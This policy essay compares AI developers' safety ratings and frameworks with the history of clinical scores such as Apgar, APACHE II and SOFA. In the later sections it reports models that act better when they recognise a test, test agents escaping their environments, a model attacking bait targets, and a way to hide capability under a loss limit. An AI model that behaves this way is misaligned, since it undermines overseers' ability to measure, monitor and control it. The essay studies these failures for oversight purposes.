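AI developers are closer to the midwife and the nurse, because they rate their own models and a high rating brings them delays, more expensive monitoring and unhappy customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. We should therefore expect developers to rate their models too low, or to give the right rating too late.

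Unlike a nurse, who can't rewrite the NEWS chart, an AI developer can keep a rating the same and change the threshold, the safeguards that the rating requires, or the promise attached to it. A search for score inflation at AI companies should therefore cover their policies as well as their ratings.

### Anthropic narrows a safeguard

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year with a safety framework. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try a task several times and counting the best attempt. Weak elicitation makes a model appear less capable, even if the threshold stays the same. Anthropic thought the effect was small, and it deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. In the same month, it downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching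 that threshold would now lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

The first disputed change, on May 14, 2025, was to ASL-3, Anthropic's safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run the model without restrictions. The old text excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. The new text excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 no longer had to stop a skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights.

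Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's refusals) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the overall risk.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who stole the weights could publish them and give everyone a model without safeguards. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive, since a company is most likely to notice that a requirement is badly written when it has to meet it.

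The rating itself went up that month. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without proof that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Within about a week, Anthropic had both given the more cautious rating and made that rating easier to meet.

### The thresholds turn out to be blurred

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10 it answered no, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do when the answer was becoming doubtful.

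Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework dropped that threshold. Anthropic explained that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come close to some of these levels, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them.

Biology was Anthropic's main example. The models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a trial ended, more powerful models were available.

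Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear signal it could take to governments and other companies. A company that isn't sure whether its own model has reached the threshold can't make a strong case to them. Anthropic also expected that no single company could build some of the safeguards for later thresholds. It considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would go against the policy's intent.

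Anthropic changed its promises instead. Its earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
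- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic argues that a pause would then leave the least careful companies ahead. In April it added a reminder that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

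### Two readings of version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the new version of the policy abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He treats this as a question of trust, since people who relied on the old promises now have less reason to rely on the new ones.

GovAI reacted negatively at first but came to a more favorable view. It points out that the old promise was never absolute. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this to include cases where competitors were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. But GovAI thinks Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worries that other companies will use the change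 as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

GovAI also describes an argument for version 3.0 that applies to score inflation. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that. Similarly, a hospital that had to close for a month whenever it recorded an Apgar score below 4 would probably record very few such scores. Removing the penalty for a declaration makes an honest score more likely.

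But the penalty was also the reason outsiders cared about the score. If a low Apgar score has no consequences, staff have no reason to falsify it, but it also doesn't help the baby. NEWS deals with this by attaching a useful and fairly small consequence, a visit from a doctor. Anthropic has moved in that direction by attaching public safety goals and regular risk reports to its thresholds. It still sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, so it still has some incentive to grade itself generously.

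Later edits had mixed effects. In April, Anthropic clarified that its remaining research threshold meant a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. This made the threshold harder to reach than those readers had assumed, since researchers would have to become several times as productive before progress doubled. Anthropic said it had always meant this, and a 2025 version that referred to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress supports that. In May, it also revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to more closely match the danger it was worried about.

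### OpenAI rates a model Critical

OpenAI's rating of Astra is the best evidence against the idea that developers always rate their models too low. OpenAI had rated every earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical.

OpenAI had not yet rated Astra's cyber capabilities as critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), but it began to act as if it had. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and stopped any work on Astra that couldn't meet the new controls (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the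 first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of its hacking ability.

The slowdown was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which kept its largest training run on hold until August 28 and was still holding back some smaller ones on September 1, when it made the Critical rating official. If OpenAI had cared only about avoiding a high rating, it could have spent August arguing about the definition. For example, Critical requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have insisted on testing a few more.

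There are also less flattering explanations. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and Constantin reports that the company's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened. Astra wasn't involved, but another low rating for a stronger model would have been hard to defend. A Critical rating can also serve as advertising, since security companies can infer from it that Astra is better at finding flaws than anything OpenAI has sold before. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

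These explanations weaken the evidence but don't make it worthless. The breach pressured OpenAI to be careful, but the company could have tightened its security without giving Astra a label it had never used before.

On August 18, while it was still deciding how to rate Astra, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. It wrote that the dangers of developing and testing models inside the company were growing, and that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Constantin notes that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

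Changing a scale while a difficult case is being rated is usually a bad sign. People would have been right to ask why if New York had redefined kidney failure in the same month it published surgeons' results. But OpenAI rated Astra by the old definition, and the rules it introduced in August were stricter than the ones they replaced. Nobody can judge the rewritten framework until OpenAI publishes it. The parts to compare will be the definition of Critical and the safeguards that go with it, because a later model could be easier to release if either is weaker.

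### Anthropic meets a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's latest upward rating appeared in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for a doubling in the speed of AI progress. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed the statement that no current model exceeded it.

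The determination rested on expected progress, which Anthropic's policy reasonably allows. Benchmark results describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will introduce safeguards late. A doctor follows the same principle by calling the intensive care team when a patient is getting worse quickly, before the patient's score reaches 7.

The timing allows for other explanations. Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment of the speed-up (AP, 2026), so staying silent would have been awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic also had different incentives in the filing than in a safety report. A company selling shares can be sued for omitting an important risk, and investors may regard faster research as good news, so a high rating was the legally safer choice and possibly the more attractive one. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

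Meeting the threshold had also come to require less of Anthropic. The company now has to pursue its own plans, such as keeping logs of all important AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' goals. The more demanding step, making a strong argument that even users backed by a major state couldn't cause a catastrophe with its models, is only a recommendation for the whole industry.

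A critic can therefore complain that Anthropic met the threshold only after removing most of what the threshold required. A defender can reply that version 3.0 was supposed to work this way, because a company can more easily be honest when it no longer has to pause. Both accounts fit the events, and outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the forecast, since the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

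### Ratings went up while requirements came down

None of these episodes shows a developer knowingly rating a model too low. The most visible ratings, those for Claude Opus 4, Astra and Anthropic's research as a whole, went up. Over the same period, Anthropic's requirements for what must follow a high rating became less demanding. This would be expected if the incentive affected the rules more than the ratings. A surgeon or nurse couldn't change the rules attached to a severity score in this way.

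The innocent explanation is that Anthropic wrote its first rules in 2023 with little idea of what later models would be like, and corrected them as it learned. Some corrections made the rules stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons. OpenAI also tightened its requirements in August 2026. Two companies and a handful of changes are too few to repeat the German comparison and check whether rules loosen most where the most money is at stake.

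Low ratings that should have been higher are also the hardest to find. A developer announces that a model is Critical, but a model that it wrongly rates below High may attract no attention. Grünebaum could detect an excess of perfect scores because he had data on millions of births. The closest example in AI is the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI admits it had underestimated. The mistake may have been honest, but it was in the direction we would expect from the incentives.

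### Models that recognize a test

In the examples so far, the person giving the score had a reason to skew it. With AI, the model being scored may also affect the result. This happens in medicine too, where some patients exaggerate their symptoms and many people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. But a doctor can check for the blood pressure effect by sending the patient home with a monitor that takes readings all day.

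AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and his colleagues asked leading models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an area under the curve of 0.83, not far behind the human score of 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Anthropic checked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening the internal activity that accompanied the model's recognition of a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least part of its good behavior seems to have depended on knowing it was being tested.

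The effect on a rating can be large. Suppose a model recognizes nine out of ten tests as tests and follows the rules in all of those. In the tests it doesn't recognize, it breaks the rules 20% of the time, as it would in real work. Evaluators will see it break the rules in 2% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will reduce the margin of error around 2% without bringing the estimate closer to 20%.

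One of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows how hard test results can be to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra may have been much better behaved, since OpenAI had trained it to respect restrictions and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. But it would also have scored zero if it had recognized the targets as bait.

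OpenAI doesn't rely on this result alone. It also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in real use and can stop the model automatically, which is the closest equivalent to sending the patient home with a monitor. If Astra tried something in real use that it never tried in tests, OpenAI might find out, unless the model could also recognize and avoid the monitoring.

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it couldn't guarantee its future assessments of sabotage risk, because models might become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It recommended that, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, developers carefully consider whether a model has tampered with the key evidence.

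A model that hides its abilities and a developer that prefers a low rating both push the risk score down. In New York, the state had its own reasons to doubt the surgeons' figures and sent people to check the records. An AI developer has little reason to doubt a reassuring test result, and usually no one else has enough access to the model to investigate further.

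## Case histories of scores used for decisions they were not built for

Even an honestly recorded score can mislead people who use it for the wrong decision. Doctors, lawyers and regulators have used the Apgar score, APACHE II and SOFA for the wrong decisions, usually because they had to make a decision and the alternative was unaided judgment. AI companies and governments now face a similar choice with two measures of how a model was trained.

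### The Apgar score as a diagnosis

A newborn who has been short of oxygen is often blue, limp and slow to breathe, so she will probably have a low Apgar score. Doctors began to infer asphyxia from a low score, and a child's later difficulties from asphyxia. Jackson traces this to the Collaborative Perinatal Study, which had linked low scores to neurological damage in large groups of babies. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases graded asphyxia by the one-minute score, with 0 to 3 as severe, though the category was not to be used for a low score alone.

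Many other things lower the Apgar score, including prematurity, infection and drugs given to the mother. Apgar had used it to detect the effects of anesthesia, so she knew that anesthesia could lower it.

Data from the Virginia hospital that Huang and colleagues studied show how weak the backward reasoning from a low Apgar score is. About 0.5% of all newborns there were diagnosed with brain damage from lack of oxygen, compared with 11% of the 482 who scored 6 or less at five minutes. That is more than twenty times the overall rate, but about nine in ten babies with a low score didn't have the condition. Even among the 121 who scored 3 or less, only 19 had it. Of the 73 babies with the diagnosis, 22 had scored 7 or more.

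Apgar scores are no better at predicting outcomes in later childhood. In 1981 Karin Nelson and Jonas Ellenberg reported on about 49,000 children from the Collaborative Perinatal Study. Of the children who developed cerebral palsy, 73% had scored 7 or more at five minutes. Of the 99 survivors who still scored 3 or less at ten minutes or later, 12 developed it.

Apgar discouraged people from using her score to predict neurological problems. In 1974, the year she died, she marveled that researchers were testing it against IQ, behavioral disorders and autism. Since then, according to Huang and colleagues, others have linked low scores to food allergy, cancer and the state of children's permanent teeth. Jackson describes a study of mostly Black young people in Philadelphia that treated low scores, combined with mothers' smoking, as a cause of later crime. She worries that a school might blame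 a child's troubles on a low Apgar score and stop looking for other causes, such as bullying or poor teaching.

In 1986 the American Academy of Pediatrics published "Use and Abuse of the Apgar Score", which described the score as "a convenient shorthand for reporting the state of the baby" and rejected it as a definition of asphyxia. In 2006 the Academy and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists wrote that people had used the score inappropriately to predict neurological outcomes. In 2015 they clarified that they meant predictions about individual children. Law firms that handle birth injuries still cite the score.

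Lawyers have some reason to use the Apgar score. A court deciding whether a hospital harmed a baby needs evidence, and the score is one of the few records that staff made within minutes of the birth, before anyone had sued. Without it, the court may have to rely on what parents and midwives remember years later. A low score is also much stronger evidence in some places than in others. In the Kenyan study of asphyxia, 15 of the 24 babies who scored below 7 had it. Asphyxia was far more common there, and the researchers defined it differently. The professional bodies object to using the score alone, but they accept it as one piece of evidence alongside the acidity of the cord blood and signs of damage to the brain and other organs.

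### APACHE II and a sepsis drug

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. In 2001 Eli Lilly had what looked like the first drug to treat it directly, drotrecogin alfa, sold as Xigris. The main result of the company's trial, PROWESS, was that 24.7% of patients died on the drug and 30.8% on a placebo (Siegel, 2002, *Assessing the use of activated protein C*).

Regulators had reasons to hesitate over approving the drug. It could cause serious bleeding. The researchers had also changed the trial's protocol and the cells that produced the drug while still recruiting patients, and had stopped the trial early because the results looked good. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a British study of the drug's use, reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) split 10 to 10 on approval.

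The benefit also seemed to depend on how sick the patients were. According to the FDA's clinical review, the trial's statistical analysis used APACHE II to adjust for differences between patients, which is close to what Knaus built it for. When analysts divided the patients by score, all of the benefit was in the sicker half. The FDA approved the drug in November 2001 for patients at high risk of death, and gave an APACHE II score of 25 or more as an example of how to identify them.

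| Patients | Deaths within 28 days on the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| PROWESS, all 1,690 patients | 24.7% | 30.8% |
| PROWESS, scores of 25 or more | 31% | 44% |
| PROWESS, scores below 25 | 19% | 19% |
| ADDRESS (a later trial), 321 patients with scores of 25 or more | 29.5% | 24.7% |
| PROWESS-SHOCK (the last trial), all 1,696 patients | 26.4% | 24.2% |

The contrast between the two halves of PROWESS is weaker evidence than it looks. If the drug had worked equally well in both, a contrast that large would have appeared by chance in only about one comparison in fifty, but researchers compared many subgroups in the same data. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) in severe sepsis*, a 2007 review of all the trials, concluded that the apparent benefit in patients with high scores might be a false positive. The benefit had disappeared when researchers defined high risk by the number of failing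 organs.

Doctors also had to calculate the score correctly for one patient at a time. Booth, Short and colleagues (2005), in *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients*, asked 56 trained staff from a later trial of the drug to score three invented patients. They got the total wrong 86% of the time. On 64 of 72 occasions, staff forgot to double the points for a kidney measurement when the kidneys had failed suddenly. For one patient, whose true score was 22, more than half of the answers were on the wrong side of 25.

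Such errors matter most near the cut-off, where many patients score: the median in an international register of severe sepsis was 22. Booth and colleagues estimated that patients with scores between 17 and 28 could have as much as a 38% chance of being placed on the wrong side of the cut-off. Six of the seven researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which stood to sell more of the drug without the cut-off. However, independent researchers had also found frequent, though smaller, scoring errors.

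Even a correctly calculated score of 25 could mean different things. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?* points out that the total includes points for age. A 76-year-old patient gets 6 points for age and needs only 19 from illness to qualify, while a 40-year-old needs all 25 from illness.

The FDA had asked for a trial in lower-risk patients, called ADDRESS, which researchers stopped because the drug was very unlikely to show a benefit. A few hundred patients in the trial still had scores of 25 or more, and among them, slightly more of those who received the drug died than of those who did not. *Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis and A Low Risk of Death* describes this result as disconcerting, though the group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

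European regulators had chosen a different criterion, the failure of two or more organs, partly because APACHE II was hard to calculate. They also granted a weaker license, "under exceptional circumstances", which meant incomplete evidence and a yearly review (European Medicines Agency, *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy*). In 2007 the agency asked for another placebo-controlled trial. That trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, found no benefit (HealthDay's figures are in the last row of the table). Eli Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on October 25, 2011 (FDA, 2011).

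The cut-off didn't make the drug fail. If the drug never worked, no score could have picked out the patients it would help. The FDA's choice in 2001 was defensible. A trial had found fewer deaths among patients given the drug, the disease killed almost a third of those on placebo, and the drug was too risky to give to everyone. Without a number, each doctor would have had to guess who was at high risk. The cut-off probably kept many less severely ill patients from getting a useless and dangerous treatment. But it also turned an unexpected pattern in one trial into a rule that looked precise, and nobody ran a new trial designed to test the drug in patients who scored above 25.

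### SOFA and the ventilators

In early 2020 hospitals feared that they would not have enough ventilators for their Covid-19 patients. Many based their rationing plans on older plans for influenza. In 2006 a Canadian group had proposed denying intensive care to patients with a SOFA score above 11, because earlier research had found that few such patients survived.

A University of Pittsburgh plan, which many American hospitals adapted, was more gradual. It gave patients 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11 and 4 for 12 or more, then added points for serious long-term illness. Patients with the fewest points had the highest priority.

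Suppose two women with Covid-19 need the same ventilator. Both get 4 SOFA points for their lungs and 1 for blood clotting. The first has a total of 5 and gets 1 priority point. The second has had kidney disease for years, and her high blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, adds 4 points. Her total is 9, so she gets 3 priority points. SOFA can't distinguish her old kidney disease from kidneys that failed yesterday. She may also get extra priority points for long-term illness, which would count her kidney disease twice.

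In 2021 Robert Raschke and his colleagues checked how well SOFA would have predicted deaths among 675 Covid-19 patients who went on ventilators in the southwestern United States. SOFA's area under the curve was only 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

SOFA predicts death much better among intensive care patients in general, who range from people recovering from routine surgery to people with five failing organs. Patients who need a ventilator for Covid-19 are much more alike. Nearly all have badly failing lungs, and many have little wrong with their other organs, so most of the score's items don't distinguish between them. A hospital rationing ventilators needs to know how well a score works among the patients who need them.

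SOFA's errors also favored white patients over Black patients. Deepshikha Ashana and her colleagues studied more than 110,000 pre-pandemic patients at 27 hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. William Miller and his colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 intensive care stays. A Black patient could therefore have lost a ventilator to a white patient whose chance of survival was no better. Miller's group found that leaving out creatinine, SOFA's blood measure of kidney function, reduced the gap. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so the creatinine measure is a plausible source of part of the bias.

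The people who wrote these plans could reasonably defend them. A doctor with two patients and one machine has to choose, and a written rule at least treats both patients by the same standard. Serving whoever arrives first favors people who live near a hospital. If an exhausted doctor decides, prejudice can influence the choice, and nobody has shown that doctors would have predicted deaths better than SOFA did. Age did predict deaths better than SOFA, but many people would consider ranking patients by age unfair, and American law restricts age discrimination. American hospitals also rarely, if ever, had to carry out the plans.

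SOFA-2 came five years too late to help the planners, but they could have used the existing score more narrowly. If it separates most patients only slightly better than chance, a hospital could use it to identify those with almost no chance of survival and draw lots among the rest. The planners could also have tested the score on the first few hundred Covid-19 patients and changed the plan within months.

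### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

AI companies have long used pretraining loss to compare ways of training a model. If a model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln(*p*). Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text the model hasn't seen, and the average is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

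On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a new use for it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict an enormous body of data, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he adds that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress in this process. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's safety checks to get worse.

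Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

His proposal has an advantage over tiers that start from a threat model. People can only write tests for dangers they have imagined, but a limit on loss could also slow down a model with abilities nobody had imagined. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach, so it can't saturate the way a benchmark does.

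Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in the same figures, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later training and learning to reason before answering. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits using only a small amount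 of text.

Pachocki named four weaknesses himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list.

- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't translate into a particular danger that anyone can test for.
- Loss misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, since some text is impossible to predict.

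Davidmanheim gives an example of the first weakness. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.4. If one reads the word as a single token and the other reads it as two, their losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier than OpenAI, even if their models were equally capable. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they weren't proposing a specific formula and that the adjustment was easy, which seems right, since companies could instead measure loss per character on the same text.

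### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 and published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of general capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

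| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit between GPT-4.5 and the others would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that at once. A less obvious trick would be to make the model always reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless symbol. Every other probability would shrink by a tenth, and the loss would rise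 by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. By METR's figures, that would hide about eight months of progress at the recent pace, and anyone could restore the model's full ability by telling it to ignore the symbol.

His third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

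Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that might have found a limit on pretraining inconvenient. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than earlier ones. But Kaplan's argument about o1 and o3 uses OpenAI's models, and Pachocki had already conceded the general point. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki had also asked for limits based on other measurements.

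### Qualified support

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, think a limit on loss "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They share the worry about later training, which alone may be enough for companies to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then find ways to improve AI without lowering the loss.

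The researchers add a problem that Pachocki's list omits. If companies keep discovering better training methods but can't use them, the unused methods pile up, and progress could jump when someone lifts or breaks the limit, or steals the methods. They call this an overhang and would prefer a rule that also slows the search for new methods.

They support the proposal anyway because it would gain time. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the delay now. They expect people to notice crude cheating, and companies could then improve the rule. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki doesn't provide for. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more skeptical because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Companies might therefore reach the limit with no convincing way to show that they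 should be allowed past it.

Supporters of a loss limit defend it much as the FDA defended APACHE II. They think that AI companies need to slow down soon and that, without a number, each company would rely on its own judgment of when to stop. Loss is better than APACHE II in one respect, because a computer calculates it, so two people using the same text and model will get the same result. But its link to danger is weak, since GPT-4o and o3 had very different abilities at the same loss.

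### Training compute

Laws already use a cruder measure, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

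Researchers had used compute to predict how loss would fall as models grew, and lawmakers then used it as a proxy for danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws are largely based on the assumption that more advanced AI comes from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

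The assumption that a training-compute threshold will capture frontier models has become less reliable. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. 机器之心 reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Most of those models would therefore fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. They may still be above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only about 10²⁴ two years later, which would put it below the EU's threshold as well.

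Training compute is easier to defend as a first filter than as a measure of risk. A company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must test and report, but can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Crossing the threshold is a reason to look more closely, much like a low one-minute Apgar score. It would be a mistake to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

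### Restrictions on releases

In 2026 the US government began restricting particular models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes two cases. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

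The role of the developers' own findings is unclear. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High in cybersecurity, and its framework allows the release of a High model with adequate safeguards, so the rating alone didn't call for the government's limit. Officials may have read the underlying test results differently, or had other evidence. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the government wouldn't explain how its testing worked.

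If officials rely on developers' ratings, they are using those ratings for a new purpose, and the threat of an export ban gives companies another reason to avoid a high rating. Officials who run their own tests would depend less on companies' candor.

### What a new use requires

Anyone who wants to use an existing score for a new decision should have to validate it again for that decision. The table lists what they should have to show and how developers could check it for a limit on loss.

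| What to show again | A check for a limit on pretraining loss |
|---|---|
| The score predicts the outcome that the new decision is about | Compare loss with hacking and AI research ability across past models, including their later training |
| It works among the cases people must now choose between | Look only at recent frontier models, since any measure can separate GPT-3.5 from Astra |
| It beats simpler alternatives | Compare it with a general capability index |
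| It is accurate enough near the cut-off | Measure the same model on several sets of text and see how much the loss varies |
| Its errors don't systematically favor one group | Give every company the same text and measure loss per character |
| The cut-off holds for cases that didn't suggest it | Fix the limit, write down which abilities should appear there, and check the next models |
| It survives people's attempts to get around it | Pay one team to raise a model's loss without weakening it, and another to catch them |
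| The action helps | Test whether monitoring improves while companies wait at the limit |

A new use doesn't always need all eight. A company that publishes its loss only to describe its progress mostly needs the fourth and fifth, while a limit that could stop a company from training its next model needs all eight.

OpenAI and Anthropic could start on the first five with models they already have, probably within weeks. The sixth needs models that don't exist yet, and nobody can complete the last until companies have waited at a limit. If the danger is too urgent for that, companies could adopt the limit provisionally, much as the European regulator licensed Xigris. They would say in advance what evidence they lacked and who would collect it, and the limit would lapse on a fixed date unless an outside reviewer renewed it. A year would be too long between reviews, since OpenAI's loss fell about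 as much in the two months after February 2026 as in a whole year before.

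## Proposals for a shared AI risk scale, checked against the clinical record

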